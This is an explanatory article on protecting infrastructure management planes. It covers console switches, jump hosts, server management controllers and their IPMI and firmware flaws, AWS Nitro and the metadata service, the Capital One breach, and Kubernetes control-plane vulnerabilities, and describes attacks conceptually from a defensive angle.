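The NSA recommends console management switches for critical devices. Like console servers, these switches accept a network connection from the administrator and pass only text to the device over a serial cable. Network engineers call this a protocol break because network packets cannot cross it.

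Managing all four devices only over serial lines removes the 12 paths between them, provided the console switch is secure. An intruder who has taken over a device could still display a false login prompt and record what the administrator types, because text has to travel in both directions.

The NSA also advises network owners to check administrators' actions by recording configuration changes, identifying by job title who approves them and who carries them out, and searching the logs for unauthorised logins and reboots. A separate management network does not protect against an authorised person who makes a bad change, by accident or on purpose.

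### Separate cables or shared ones

In the example, physical separation requires at least one extra switch and four extra cables. A provider with hundreds of sites would have to buy this equipment for each one. Virtual segmentation avoids most of that cost by sharing existing equipment.

A switch that uses virtual local area networks, a common form of virtual segmentation, assigns its ports to numbered groups and passes traffic only within a group. If management uses group 10 and the workloads use group 20, an engineer who types 10 instead of 20 for one workload's port puts that workload on the management network. With physically separate networks, a technician would have to plug a cable into the wrong socket to make a similar mistake. Encryption keeps the misplaced workload from reading administrators' passwords in transit but does not stop it from trying to log in, so access lists and strong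 authentication are more important on shared switches.

When administrators and workloads share network equipment, a switch crash, a cut cable or congestion can also cut off both at once. Jones gives the example of a provider with a million home subscribers, where a worm has infected many of their computers. If those computers flood the network, routers can lose contact with one another and engineers can lose the tools they need to respond. He recommends that devices give management traffic priority, but warns that messages may still fail to cross a saturated link.

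Separate switches and cables avoid most of these failures, though one digger can still cut two cables in the same trench. Virtual segmentation can protect reasonably well against eavesdropping and unauthorised logins if it is configured correctly, but a physically separate connection is much better for recovering from a network failure.

### One login server on both networks

Even with a well-separated network, a company must check administrators' passwords, and it may use its existing login server to do so. In the earlier example, one server attached to both networks restored all 80 routes from the workloads to the devices with only 24 connections, 20 to the workloads and 4 to the devices. Sharing a logging server in the same way would give every workload a second route to every device, for a total of 160 routes.

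An intruder who controls one workload first attacks the login server. The NSA warns about "Pass-the-Hash", a method that uses hashes, the scrambled forms in which computers store passwords. Some login systems accept the hash itself as proof of identity, so the intruder does not need the password. If an administrator has recently logged in to the workload, its memory may still hold a usable hash, which may be enough to log in to the server.

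The intruder can open connections from the server to the four management ports. The devices also check logins against the server, so the intruder can make it approve an account of their choice. Access lists may not help, because they probably allow connections from the server's address.

A firewall could let the devices query the server but stop the server from opening connections to them. This would block the direct route, but the intruder could still approve false logins for somebody with another way in. A separate login server for each network, which Kaeo found at many providers, is a more complete solution. The workloads then have 20 connections to one server and the devices have 4 to the other, with no route between the two groups. The company has to pay for another server and keep two sets of accounts up to date.

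A server attached to two networks can create routes between them. The NSA calls this flaw "often overlooked" in virtually segmented networks, but it would also occur between physically separate ones.

### Jump hosts and the administrator's computer

A jump host, or bastion host, is a closely guarded computer that administrators log in to before connecting to the devices. Each device can then refuse management connections from any other address, and the company can monitor administrators' access in one place.

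Some of the providers in Kaeo's survey used jump hosts because older equipment did not support SSH, or because SSH keys were troublesome to replace after an engineer renamed a device or swapped its processor card. Engineers used SSH to reach the jump host and then Telnet, an older protocol without encryption, to reach the device. The providers knew that passwords were readable on the Telnet connection, so they blocked Telnet from everywhere except the jump hosts, and kept and examined more detailed logs.

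A jump host controls where connections to the devices come from, but it cannot verify who is operating the computer connecting to it. If an administrator reads email on the same laptop she uses to reach the jump host, an attachment can infect the laptop with malicious software that records her password. A one-time code would prevent the software from using that password later, but the software could also wait until she has logged in and send its own commands through her session.

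Every check in the network would then succeed, because the jump host would receive a valid login and the devices would receive a connection from an approved address and an authorised account. None of the 20 workloads would have a route to the management ports, but an email would have reached those ports through the laptop and the jump host. The NCSC's "browse-down" rule guards against this.

The problem grows if the management network becomes an extension of the office network. Jake Khuon, another participant in the 2002 debate, raised that possibility and expected many network engineers to object. Office computers need email, file sharing and printing, and an intruder could start from any of them that can reach the jump host.

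The NSA's dedicated computers avoid this but are somewhat inconvenient. An administrator who needs email uses a different machine, or connects from the trusted computer to a less trusted one ("browsing down") and reads it there.

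## Management processors built into servers, 1998 to 2026

The baseboard management controller (BMC) on a server's main board can switch on a server that is off and repair one whose operating system no longer starts. A serial console can do neither, because it is useful only while the machine is running well enough to respond.

### A second computer on the main board

According to the security training company SANS, a BMC is typically a separate ARM processor, the type of chip found in most phones. It has its own memory, network address and firmware (software stored on a chip instead of the server's disks). It starts as soon as the server has electricity, even if nobody has pressed the power button, and keeps running if the operating system crashes.

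Suppose the web shop has grown and now runs on its own server, which stops responding one night. The administrator connects to the BMC over the management network and logs in with a BMC account, which is separate from the operating system's accounts. She checks the temperature and fan sensors for a hardware fault, then opens a remote console. The BMC sends her the picture that a monitor plugged into the server would show, and passes her typing to the server as if it came from a local keyboard.

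If a restart doesn't help, she can attach a disk image from her own computer. The server treats the image as a plugged-in drive, so she can start the server from it and reinstall the operating system. She can also use the BMC to update the firmware that starts the server.

These functions work without the operating system because the BMC connects directly to the hardware. Eclypsium, which sells firmware security, says the BMC has continual access to the server's files, memory, keyboard, screen and firmware, and needs this access to reinstall the machine. An intruder who controls the BMC gets the same access. In SC Media's *IPMI bug in BMCs found after 22 years, exposes 24,000-plus servers*, the security executive Kevin Surace compares this to gaining physical access to the server.

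### IPMI, Redfish and Intel's version for office computers

Intel led the work on a common standard for these controllers, the Intelligent Platform Management Interface (IPMI), which first appeared in September 1998. It defined messages that let one program manage servers from different makers. Version 1.5 (2001) carried the messages over a network, and version 2.0 (2004) added stronger authentication and a remote text console. More than 200 companies supported the standard, and many sold their controllers under their own names, such as HPE's Integrated Lights-Out (iLO) and Dell's iDRAC.

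The standards body DMTF introduced Redfish, a successor to IPMI, in 2015. Redfish uses the same kind of encrypted web requests as ordinary online services. Many servers still support both, so a server with Redfish may still have IPMI's weaknesses until an administrator turns IPMI off.

Intel's Active Management Technology does a similar job for office computers, using a small processor in the chipset. It has had serious flaws too. *BlackHat2026 LightsOut* (2026), a conference presentation on BMC security, lists two Intel security advisories from 2017 in its research timeline.

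### Shared network sockets

The BMC's separation from the server can fail at the network socket. According to Network World's *Out of band, out of mind*, many servers have a single socket that the BMC shares with the operating system. The network card sends the BMC its packets over an internal link and the rest to the operating system. This saves a cable and a switch port per server, but it puts the BMC behind the same switch port and access list as the workload.

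A shared socket can also expose a BMC by accident. If the BMC's settings reset, it may automatically request an address from whatever network the cable connects to. HD Moore, a co-founder of the security company runZero, told Network World that such mistakes usually explain why researchers keep finding BMCs on the public internet.

An exposed BMC gives attackers another computer to break into. Supermicro's *BMC Server Management Feature Guide* (2022), written for its server customers, warns that a BMC has its own operating system and network software, which could be open to attack. In the earlier example, if both servers' BMCs were connected to the ordinary network, the 20 workloads would again have 20 × 2 = 40 direct paths to administrative ports.

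### The interface inside the server

The separation is also incomplete inside the server, where IPMI gives the operating system several channels for sending commands to the BMC. Monitoring software uses them to read sensors, and administrators can use them to set up a new BMC before it has a network address. According to Eclypsium, these channels cannot authenticate the sender. Any program with full administrative rights on the server can therefore send commands to the BMC, even though the workload is not supposed to be able to reach the administrator's tools.

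When a company runs its own software on its own server, an intruder with those rights can already read the company's data. Controlling the BMC also lets the intruder keep access after the company reinstalls the operating system, and attack other devices from the management network.

In a cloud, a hypervisor, software that divides a physical machine into isolated virtual machines, normally keeps customers from reaching this interface. Eclypsium notes that a customer who broke out of a virtual machine might use the interface to attack the BMC, and then use the BMC to attack other customers on the same hardware.

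Jeffery, Herrenschmidt, Kerr and colleagues (2019) disclosed a flaw that bypassed the command channels. Their report, *CVE-2019-6260*, takes its title from the flaw's number in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Two common BMC chips made by ASPEED let the server's operating system read and write the BMC's memory. ASPEED had included this access so that engineers could recover a BMC while developing its firmware, or run one that had no firmware. But it also let an intruder replace the BMC's firmware, change its passwords or disable it until someone cut the power.

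The flaw affected firmware from several suppliers because it came from the chips and their usual settings. INCIBE's *CVE-2019-6260* (2019), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, gives it a severity of 9.8 out of 10. Fixing it could require changes to both the BMC's firmware and the server's. Some of the changes disabled functions that the server used, so OpenBMC, an open-source firmware project, left it to each hardware platform's maintainers to turn on the fix.

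Jeffery and colleagues mention a debate over whether the flaw was local or remote, which depends on whether the connection between server and BMC counts as a network. For a company that owns its server, the distinction is mostly a matter of terminology. But when a provider rents out a server, it keeps control of the BMC, so the connection crosses a boundary between two organisations.

### A rented server's next customer

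A customer who rents a bare-metal server gets a whole physical machine, with no hypervisor between their software and the hardware. When the rental ends, the provider wipes the disks and rents the machine to someone else. The BMC's firmware is on a separate chip, so wiping the disks does not affect it.

Eclypsium tested this in practice at SoftLayer, IBM's cloud service. Its researchers rented a server from a data centre with only a few machines of that model, which improved their chances of getting it back. They changed one bit in a comment inside the BMC's firmware as a harmless marker and added a BMC account. Then they returned the server and rented others until they received one with the same serial number.

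IBM had removed the extra account, but the altered bit was still there, so IBM had not rewritten the firmware between customers. The BMC's logs and main password also remained. A new customer could learn from the logs what the previous one had been doing, and a former customer who knew the password could more easily take over the machine later.

Eclypsium tested one server at one provider and did not claim that anyone had attacked IBM's customers this way. The experiment did show that a malicious change could have survived as the harmless one did. Eclypsium first told IBM about the problem in September 2018 and had still seen no fix in mid-February 2019.

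IBM rated the problem low in severity, while Eclypsium scored it 9.3 out of 10. The Register (2019) pointed out that Eclypsium sells products against this kind of threat. Eclypsium's score is still easier to defend as a measure of potential harm, because altered BMC firmware could give a former customer access to the next one's data. The test does not show how likely such an attack was.

Providers can reduce this risk by rewriting the BMC's firmware and changing its password before each new rental. Some large cloud companies have gone further and moved their controls onto dedicated cards.

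### The IPMI 2.0 login weakness

Other attacks on BMCs start from the network. During an IPMI 2.0 login, the BMC sends a code calculated partly from the account's password before it has verified the user's identity. An attacker can save the code and test password guesses against it on another computer. The BMC receives only one request, so a limit on failed logins does not help.

Dan Farmer's research revealed in 2013 that BMCs using IPMI disclose password hashes before login. The Hacker News' *24,650 Internet-Exposed BMCs Disclose IPMI Password Hashes Before Login* (2026) gives this weakness a severity of 7.5 and cites Dell's explanation that no patch exists because the problem is in the specification. A BMC that follows the standard is therefore vulnerable. Administrators can use long random passwords, keep attackers off the BMC's network, or turn IPMI off.

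In May 2026, Lava, an Israeli security company, searched the internet and found 36,872 server management controllers answering IPMI requests, of which 24,650 sent a code derived from a password. According to Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026), about a third of the captured codes came from passwords that were in public wordlists or followed predictable factory formats.

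Even a unique factory password may be too short. To comply with a California law, Supermicro replaced its shared default password with a different string of ten capital letters for each server. There are about 141 trillion such strings, and Lava estimated that eight graphics processors could try them all in about an hour. Each extra letter multiplies the work by 26, so the same equipment would need about 35,000 years to try every 16-letter password. Supermicro said it would consider improvements for future hardware.

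Estimates of how many BMCs are exposed vary. Moore presented new research at the Black Hat and DEF CON security conferences in August 2026. Network World reports that his scan found about 51,000 devices on the internet answering IPMI requests, and that 23,000 to 25,000 of them disclosed a password-derived code. TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers* puts the number of exposed BMCs at 86,000.

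Spider's Web's *Twoje dane na wyciągnięcie kursora. Bo przyoszczędzili na serwerach* (2026), a Polish account based on Ars Technica's reporting, says that 75,000 of the 86,000 still had the 2013 weakness. That number is hard to reconcile with Moore's other figures, because the weakness is in IPMI and he found only about 51,000 devices responding to IPMI requests. About 25,000 is a safer figure because Moore and Lava both arrived at it, although both relied at least partly on the same search engine, Shodan.

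### Known attacks

American Megatrends (AMI) supplies BMC firmware called MegaRAC to many server makers, so a single flaw in it can affect several brands. On 11 March 2025, Eclypsium disclosed a MegaRAC flaw that let an attacker bypass the login. Censys' *July 2 Advisory* reports that AMI rated the flaw 10.0, the maximum severity.

The flaw was in the Redfish Host Interface, the newer standard's channel between a server and its BMC. An attacker elsewhere on the network could make a request look as if it came from the server, and the BMC would accept it without a password. Eclypsium's *A Historic First* warns that an attacker could then install malicious firmware, damage the hardware with excessive voltage or make a server restart endlessly.

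CISA (2025), the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, cited evidence of active exploitation when it added the flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities, but did not name any attackers or victims. It listed the flaw on 25 June, and federal agencies had until 16 July to deal with it, according to the entry in the US government's vulnerability database (NVD, *CVE-2024-54085*).

Eclypsium says it was the first BMC flaw on CISA's list, but attackers had already exploited another. In 2021, researchers found iLOBleed, malware that hid in the firmware of HPE's controllers, survived reinstallation of the operating system and destroyed data on the servers' disks. Spider's Web reports that the malware used a flaw HPE had fixed four years earlier, on servers whose administrators had not installed the update.

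Lava also found a ransom note on the login page of an exposed HPE controller. The note claimed that the server's data was encrypted and demanded 0.3 bitcoin. Nobody has confirmed the encryption, but someone had at least gained enough control of the controller to change its login page.

### New flaws in 2026

In April 2026 Cisco fixed ten flaws in its server controller. The worst let an attacker without an account change any user's password, including an administrator's (Help Net Security, *Cisco IMC auth bypass vulnerability allows attackers to alter user passwords (CVE-2026-20093)*, 2026). There was no sign at the time that attackers had used any of them.

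Moore's research that August was much broader. Network World reports 123 confirmed vulnerabilities across eight vendors, most still unpatched. The new flaws raised the share of BMCs that an attacker could get into without cracking a password from about 12 percent to about a third on internal company networks, and from about 8 percent to 21 percent on the public internet. Moore's company sells tools for finding exposed devices, so it benefits from attention to the problem, and its figures for internal networks come from its own customers.

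One of the flaws came from an attempt to fix the 2013 weakness. Supermicro had added a built-in password to stop its controllers from revealing codes derived from passwords, and Moore found that this password let someone bypass the login.

*Lights Out* (todb, September 2026) presented runZero's findings of critical login and privilege flaws in OpenBMC's IPMI code. Large companies including Supermicro, Intel and Google use OpenBMC, so the flaws could affect all of their products that rely on the shared code. The firmware had a serious error in how it checked logins even though it is open source and anyone can inspect it.

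A BMC that offers a web page, a remote console and several network protocols needs far more software than the small, completely checkable mechanism Anderson wanted. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports 18 vulnerabilities in one widely used AMI firmware package. The package lacked several protections against memory errors that are standard in modern systems. From the BMC, NVIDIA's researchers gained access to the server's operating system without any of its passwords.

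### Signed firmware and roots of trust

If a BMC accepts only firmware with a valid digital signature, an intruder cannot simply install an altered copy. The maker calculates a short fingerprint of the firmware and signs it with a secret key. Before installing an update, the BMC recalculates the fingerprint and checks it against the signature. Changing even one bit would give a different fingerprint, so this check would have rejected the firmware containing Eclypsium's marker at SoftLayer.

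Signatures do not protect against flaws in the maker's own firmware. Eclypsium also notes that some BMCs did not check signatures, and that malicious software could exploit flaws in others to bypass the check. The ASPEED flaw was even harder to guard against, because it let an intruder write to the BMC directly without using the normal update process.

A hardware root of trust covers some of these gaps by checking the firmware again when the machine starts. It is a component that ordinary software cannot alter, such as a separate security chip. In one common design, it checks the first piece of firmware before letting it run, that piece checks the next, and so on. Other designs only record each piece's fingerprint, which administrators can later compare with the expected value. Both designs can reveal altered firmware, but an intruder who takes over unaltered firmware while it is running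 may not change its fingerprint.

Administrators can also disable the interface between the operating system and the BMC, and Network World recommends doing so wherever it isn't needed. Monitoring software on the server then has to get its readings another way. Turning off the IPMI command channel would not have closed ASPEED's direct access to memory, which had separate settings.

In June 2023 the NSA and CISA published joint guidance on protecting BMCs. CISA (2023) noted that organisations often overlooked strong passwords, firmware updates and network separation. Industrial Cyber's *CISA, NSA release information sheet to network defenders on protecting BMCs* lists the recommendations, which include replacing default passwords, putting BMCs on an isolated virtual network and checking for updates every month or quarter. The guidance also recommends protecting unused BMCs, since someone might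 connect one by accident. The same week, CISA ordered federal agencies to disconnect exposed management interfaces from the internet or restrict access to them.

The guidance also recommends monitoring the BMC's firmware through a root of trust where the hardware supports it. The security chips in some servers do not collect data about the BMC, so buyers need to check what a chip covers. Older servers may have no way to monitor the BMC's firmware, and the guidance advises moving sensitive workloads to newer ones.

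### Invisible to defenders too

Critics object that a BMC has full power over a server but runs outside its operating system, where the people defending the server cannot see it. Security software usually runs inside the operating system. According to the joint guidance, antivirus programs, intrusion detection and several other standard tools are ineffective against a compromised BMC. An intruder in the BMC can switch off some of the server's protections, and reinstalling the operating system will not remove malicious firmware.

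The interface inside the server makes this worse because an intruder with administrative rights can use it to attack the BMC. Defenders with the same rights can use it only to read the BMC's own status data, which a compromised BMC can falsify, so the separation then protects the intruder.

Some of the invisibility, however, comes from neglect. Justin Beals, head of the compliance company Strike Graph, told SC Media that BMCs almost never appear in companies' vulnerability scans or equipment lists. Neal Ziring, a technical director at the NSA, said in a 2023 NSA press release that organisations often overlooked BMC security. Yet Lava and runZero found tens of thousands of BMCs by scanning from outside, and the companies that own them could scan their own networks too.

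Cloudflare, which runs servers in more than 270 cities, has shown that an operator can monitor its BMCs. It checked records of logins, restarts and firmware changes, and found no malicious activity. However, an intruder with full control of a BMC might alter its records. Defenders have better evidence if they also watch traffic on the management network and get firmware fingerprints from a separate root of trust.

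Removing BMCs would make servers easier to defend in one respect, but technicians would have to visit the data centre to restart or reinstall a crashed machine, which is rarely practical for an operator with thousands of servers. The objection to BMCs is therefore strongest where nobody can independently check the BMC's firmware, and much weaker where the operator can monitor the BMC without relying on its own reports.

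## How cloud providers keep customers' workloads away from their controls, 2006 to 2026

A cloud provider rents machines to strangers, some of whom may be hostile, and lets them run any program with full administrative rights. Amazon Web Services (AWS) has faced this problem since 2006, when it launched a trial version of Elastic Compute Cloud (EC2), its virtual machine rental service (AWS, 2024).

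Customers need some access to the provider's control plane because they have to create and stop their own machines, and the programs on those machines need settings and credentials.

### A privileged machine on every host

Several customers' virtual machines usually share one physical computer, the host, and the hypervisor keeps them apart. AWS's *Traditional virtualization primer* explains that a virtual machine runs most of its instructions directly on the processor. A web shop's virtual machine can add two prices without involving the hypervisor, but if it tries to change one of the processor's control registers, which could affect other customers, the hypervisor steps in, works out a permitted result and returns control to the virtual machine.

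A hypervisor that did only this could be fairly simple. But each virtual machine also needs a network connection and a disk, so programs called device models imitate these and pass the traffic to the real hardware. The device models and the provider's management software need an operating system, which commonly runs in a privileged virtual machine, known in the Xen hypervisor as domain 0, or dom0. On early EC2 hosts, dom0 ran Amazon's version of Linux.

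Dom0 ran part of the provider's control plane on the same processor as the customers' programs. It also handled data from those programs, so a flaw in a device model could let a customer into dom0. A customer who took over dom0 could reach every other customer on the host.

In May 2015 the security company CrowdStrike disclosed VENOM, a flaw of this kind in a widely used device model that imitated a floppy-disk controller. Virtual machines had kept the controller although hardly anybody still used floppy disks. AWS said the flaw did not put its customers at risk, but other providers had to update their hosts.

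### Moving the controls onto separate cards

AWS gradually moved dom0's work onto Nitro Cards, circuit boards inside the server with their own processors. AWS's *The Nitro System journey* says the C5 machine type, introduced in 2017, was the first to need no dom0. The cards handle networking and storage, and one of them, the Nitro Controller, takes commands from the EC2 control plane. A much smaller hypervisor remains on the main processor. A separate security chip checks the server's firmware at start-up and protects it from unauthorised changes.

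When the owner of the web shop clicks "stop", the EC2 control plane sends a command to the Nitro Controller over a secure network channel. The controller accepts the command only if it is authenticated and authorised. The controller then tells the hypervisor, over a private connection inside the server, to stop the virtual machine. The hypervisor does so and returns the result.

Commands always start at the control plane and move inward. AWS's *Passive communications design* says that in normal operation neither the hypervisor nor the controller ever initiates communication, and the hypervisor has no networking software to do so. The controller even waits for the control plane to request routine measurements of how busy the machines are.

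This applies the NCSC's "browse-down" rule to machines, and it also makes break-ins easier to spot. An ordinary server contacts other computers all day, so one more outgoing connection attracts little attention. If a Nitro Controller tries to open a connection, something has gone wrong, and AWS designed EC2 to block the attempt and alert its staff.

On a bare-metal server, the Nitro Controller manages the main board through the security chip and a private connection to the baseboard management controller (BMC). This should prevent one customer's firmware changes from remaining on the server for the next customer, as Eclypsium's changes did at SoftLayer.

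The design also limits AWS's own staff. AWS says that nobody, at any level of privilege, can log in to a Nitro host or read a customer's memory. Staff do maintenance through a small set of logged administrative commands, none of which gives access to customers' data. As a result, engineers cannot examine some rare faults where they occur. They have to work with the customer to reproduce the fault on separate test hardware, which AWS admits is less convenient.

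### What NCC Group checked

In late 2022 AWS hired NCC Group, a British security consultancy, to review these claims. Liguori announced in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities* that the review had found "no gaps" in the design that would compromise the claims.

NCC Group examined seven claims. Four are that AWS employees cannot log in to a host, reach customers' content through administrative commands, read encrypted storage, or read encrypted network traffic. The other three are that every administrative command requires authentication and authorisation, that AWS logs every use of these commands, and that hosts run only tested and signed software from an authorised deployment service.

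*Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System* (Redford and Kuan, 2023), the French edition of the review, describes the limits on staff. An employee receives a short-lived token for particular commands and machines. Quotas limit how many machines the employee can affect in a given period, so a malicious employee should do about as much damage as a small hardware failure. The design includes no emergency procedure for bypassing the protections.

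The consultants relied mainly on interviews with AWS engineers and on AWS's documents, and did no hands-on testing. They did not assess the hypervisor, the cards or the cards' software. Redford and Kuan write that they cannot vouch that the finished system matches the design, or that AWS will not change it later, by choice or because it is forced to.

NCC Group's review is good evidence that AWS did not plan a back door for its staff. It is weak evidence about whether a hostile customer could break out of a virtual machine, because such an attack would target the hypervisor, which the review did not cover.

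### Proving that virtual machines stay apart

AWS has since tried to prove mathematically that part of its hypervisor works. Mulligan (2025), in *Nitro Isolation Engine*, announced a small program beneath the hypervisor that controls the tables determining which physical memory each virtual machine can use. The rest of the hypervisor has to go through it. Saidi, in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, describes it as the only component that mediates access to customers' data, and says it is small enough to be practical to check. This design closely resembles Anderson's reference monitor. InfoQ (2026) reported that AWS made it generally available in June 2026, but only on machines with its Graviton5 processor.

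A proof covers every possible sequence of the commands it deals with, while a test can only confirm that one virtual machine cannot read another's memory in the sequences that were run. For confidentiality, the AWS team proved that an observer could not tell apart two situations that differ only in a virtual machine's private data, except through information the machine is allowed to release. For integrity, they proved that operations on one machine leave another's private data unchanged. They also proved that the code follows its specification and is free of certain memory errors.

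The models and proofs ran to about 260,000 lines in December 2025, and Chong, Dockins and colleagues reported about 330,000 in 2026. These lines are a mathematical argument that a computer checks, and the program itself is far smaller.

Mulligan wrote that the engine behaves as specified "for all operations", but Chong and colleagues give a later, more detailed list that is narrower and is the better guide. Their proofs covered the main commands for managing virtual machines, power management, various utility commands and some of the error handling, but not yet the management of attached devices or the virtual interrupt controller, which signals a virtual machine when an event needs handling. AWS says it plans to let outsiders inspect the code and proofs.

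The proofs also assume that the hardware works correctly, and processors have had serious flaws. In *Rain*, Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues tested whether old processor flaws could still leak data between virtual machines in commercial clouds. They rented machines from Google and AWS as ordinary customers would, with both companies' permission, and attacked only their own virtual machines.

On Google's cloud, researchers extracted a web server's secret encryption key from another virtual machine in 15 hours on average. On AWS's C5 instance type, they obtained some non-sensitive data from the host but nothing from other virtual machines, because AWS's hypervisor keeps customers' sensitive data out of its own memory map. Neither company's monitoring detected the attacks. Both companies installed a fix, and Google paid a reward of more than $150,000, the largest in its cloud programme to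 that point.

AWS says in *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* that customers' machines never share certain processor caches, which rules out leaks between customers that depend on such sharing. The C5 result is consistent with that claim, and it is stronger evidence than a design review because it comes from an outside test on working servers. But the test covers only one older type of machine and one family of attacks.

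### The metadata service

AWS deliberately left one control channel that workloads can reach. A program on a virtual machine often needs credentials for other cloud services, such as the AWS storage service where the web shop may keep its product photos. Customers used to write these credentials into their programs or copy them to each machine by hand, and anyone who obtained a copy could use them for a long time.

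The metadata service solved this problem. It has the same internal address on every virtual machine, and only software on the machine can contact it. A program can request the machine's settings from it, along with temporary credentials that AWS replaces frequently. The credentials belong to a role, a set of permissions that the owner attaches to the machine.

In the first version, a program needed only to send an ordinary web request to that address. The service required no password, because requests from inside the machine were assumed to come from the customer's own software.

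Suppose the web shop lets suppliers add a photo by typing in the photo's web address. The shop's server fetches and displays whatever is at that address. If an attacker types in the metadata service's address, the server fetches and displays the shop's credentials. Security engineers call this server-side request forgery, and it makes the shop a confused deputy. The attacker can then use the credentials from another computer, because the provider accepts commands from anywhere on the internet.

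### The Capital One breach

In March 2019 an intruder took the personal details of about 106 million people in the United States and Canada from Capital One, an American bank that stored credit-card applications on AWS. The data included about 140,000 US Social Security numbers and 80,000 linked bank account numbers. Capital One learned of the theft from an outsider's tip in July.

The intruder had got in through a web application firewall, which filters requests before they reach a website. Capital One had misconfigured the firewall, so it could forward an outsider's requests to internal addresses. That August, AWS told Senator Ron Wyden it believed the intruder had used server-side request forgery. The firewall's role also had permission to list and read the bank's stored files, which a firewall would not normally need.

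A US banking regulator fined Capital One $80 million in 2020, and the bank later agreed to pay $190 million to settle a lawsuit brought on behalf of the people affected. The $270 million total excludes the bank's own costs for investigation and repairs.

AWS blamed Capital One's firewall settings and overly broad permissions. In October 2019 Wyden and Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Amazon, arguing that its competitors had protected their customers against this kind of attack years earlier. Capital One could have prevented the theft with narrower permissions, but AWS's design also let an attacker obtain a working credential with one misdirected web request.

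### A session token and a hop limit

AWS released a second version of its EC2 instance metadata service in November 2019. AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities* calls the first version "fully secure" but describes four ways customers' mistakes could expose it and how the new version guards against them.

A program must now get a secret session token before it can request settings or credentials. It sends the service a PUT request, a type that web programs normally use to upload data, and the service returns the token. The program must include the token in every later request for settings or credentials. A token lasts up to six hours and works only on the virtual machine that requested it.

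In the example of the product photo, the attacker controls only the address that the shop's server fetches. The server sends an ordinary GET request, the type that browsers use to load pages. That request has no token, so it gets no credentials. AWS found that the vast majority of misconfigured firewalls would not forward PUT requests. The service also refuses a token to any request with a header that forwarding programs commonly add to show its origin.

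The hop limit keeps the session token from leaving a virtual machine that its owner has accidentally set up to forward network traffic for outsiders. Every internet packet carries a counter. Each device that forwards the packet subtracts one from the counter and discards the packet if the counter reaches zero. A typical packet starts at 64, but the packet with the session token starts at 1 by default. A program on the same machine receives it before any subtraction. If the machine tries to forward it to somebody outside, the counter drops to zero and the machine discards the packet.

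Version 2 does not protect against an intruder who can run programs on the virtual machine, since any program there can request its own token. Some flaws also let an attacker choose the type of request and its headers, which may be enough to get a token and use it. The token also does not limit what the credentials can do. An intruder who got past the new checks at Capital One could still have used the same broad permissions to read the bank's files.

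AWS also left the first version on because many customers' programs depended on it. An attacker could still use the old version unless the owner had turned it off, so protection depends on how many machines enforce version 2. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* found that 7 percent did in 2022 and 21 percent in 2023. Datadog put the share at 32 percent in 2024, and Tafani-Dereeper (2025), in *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study*, put it at about half, with older machines lagging behind. Datadog sells security tools, but it has tracked the same measure each year, and the upward trend is clear.

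Defaults explain much of the delay. Another edition of Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* notes that Microsoft's and Google's clouds enforce comparable protection by default, while AWS customers historically had to turn it on for each machine. AWS later announced that new machine types would support only version 2, though InfoQ (2023) reported that customers could still enable the old version. Six years after AWS released version 2, about half the machines in Datadog's data still accepted the kind of request used in the Capital One breach.

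The hop limit can cause trouble for containers, because a packet may use up a hop between the virtual machine and a container inside it. AWS therefore lets customers raise the limit to two. Any container on the machine may then be able to obtain the machine's credentials, unless the owner blocks its access another way.

### Kubernetes and its API server

Kubernetes, which Google released as free software in 2014, is the most common system for running large numbers of containers across a group of machines, called a cluster. The main part of its control plane is the API server, which receives every request to change the cluster. If the owner of the web shop wants three copies of it running, she sends a request to the API server, and other components start the containers and replace any that fail.

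In a typical cluster, every container can open a connection to the API server. By default, Kubernetes also puts a credential for the server in a file inside each container. A monitoring program may need this access to list the other containers, but a web shop has no use for it.

The default credential normally permits very little, but an intruder who takes over the shop starts with a valid identity and a route to the control plane. Some administrators also give that identity extra permissions to make a program work. Since 2021 Kubernetes has issued credentials that expire and that stop working when the container is deleted. NSA and CISA guidance recommends turning off the automatic credential for containers that do not need it.

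Some owners have also left their controls open to the internet. In February 2018 the security company RedLock reported that Tesla had a Kubernetes management page with no password. Intruders had used it to mine cryptocurrency on Tesla's machines, and the cluster contained credentials for the company's AWS account. In 2022 the Shadowserver Foundation, which scans the internet for insecure systems, found more than 380,000 Kubernetes API servers that responded to its requests. Few of them needed to be reachable from the public internet, although a response does not prove that a stranger could control the cluster, since many servers return their version number to anyone.

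Providers will run the Kubernetes API server for customers. AWS commissioned NCC Group to review its managed Kubernetes service as well, and says the review affirmed its claims about how it protects customers' content. The customer still decides what each container may do inside the cluster.

### The ingress-nginx flaw

In March 2025 the security company Wiz and the Kubernetes project disclosed CVE-2025-1974, a critical flaw in ingress-nginx. This add-on routes requests from the internet to the right container, and the Kubernetes project estimated that more than 40 percent of clusters used it.

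When an administrator adds a rule, such as one that sends visitors for a certain web address to the shop, the API server can have ingress-nginx check it first. The add-on's admission controller turns the rule into a configuration and tests it. Only the API server needs to contact the admission controller, but the controller accepted requests without a password from anything on the containers' shared network. A malicious rule could make the test run an attacker's code.

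By default, ingress-nginx could read all the secrets in the cluster, including passwords and encryption keys. An intruder in one ordinary container could therefore take over the whole cluster without any Kubernetes credentials. The API server's login checks did not stop this, because the intruder could send a malicious rule straight to the admission controller.

The flaw received a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. Wiz estimated that 43 percent of cloud environments were vulnerable, and found more than 6,500 clusters that exposed the component to the internet. Owners could install a corrected version, turn the check off, or set network rules so that only the API server could contact the component. Those rules would have stopped the attack from a container even before anyone knew about the flaw. In November 2025 the Kubernetes project announced that it would stop maintaining ingress-nginx in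 March 2026, partly because few people were working on it.

### Azurescape

The consequences are worse when several customers share one cluster. Microsoft's Azure Container Instances ran customers' containers on clusters that Microsoft managed, so customers never saw the control plane. In September 2021 researchers at Palo Alto Networks disclosed a flaw, which they named Azurescape, that could have let one customer take over a cluster running other customers' containers.

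The service started customers' containers with an almost five-year-old version of runC, a common program for running containers. That version had a known flaw that let a container break out onto the machine running it, and a fix had been available since early 2019. Microsoft seems to have expected that a customer might get this far, because it put each customer's containers on a separate virtual machine. The break-out alone gave the researchers control of only their own virtual machine.

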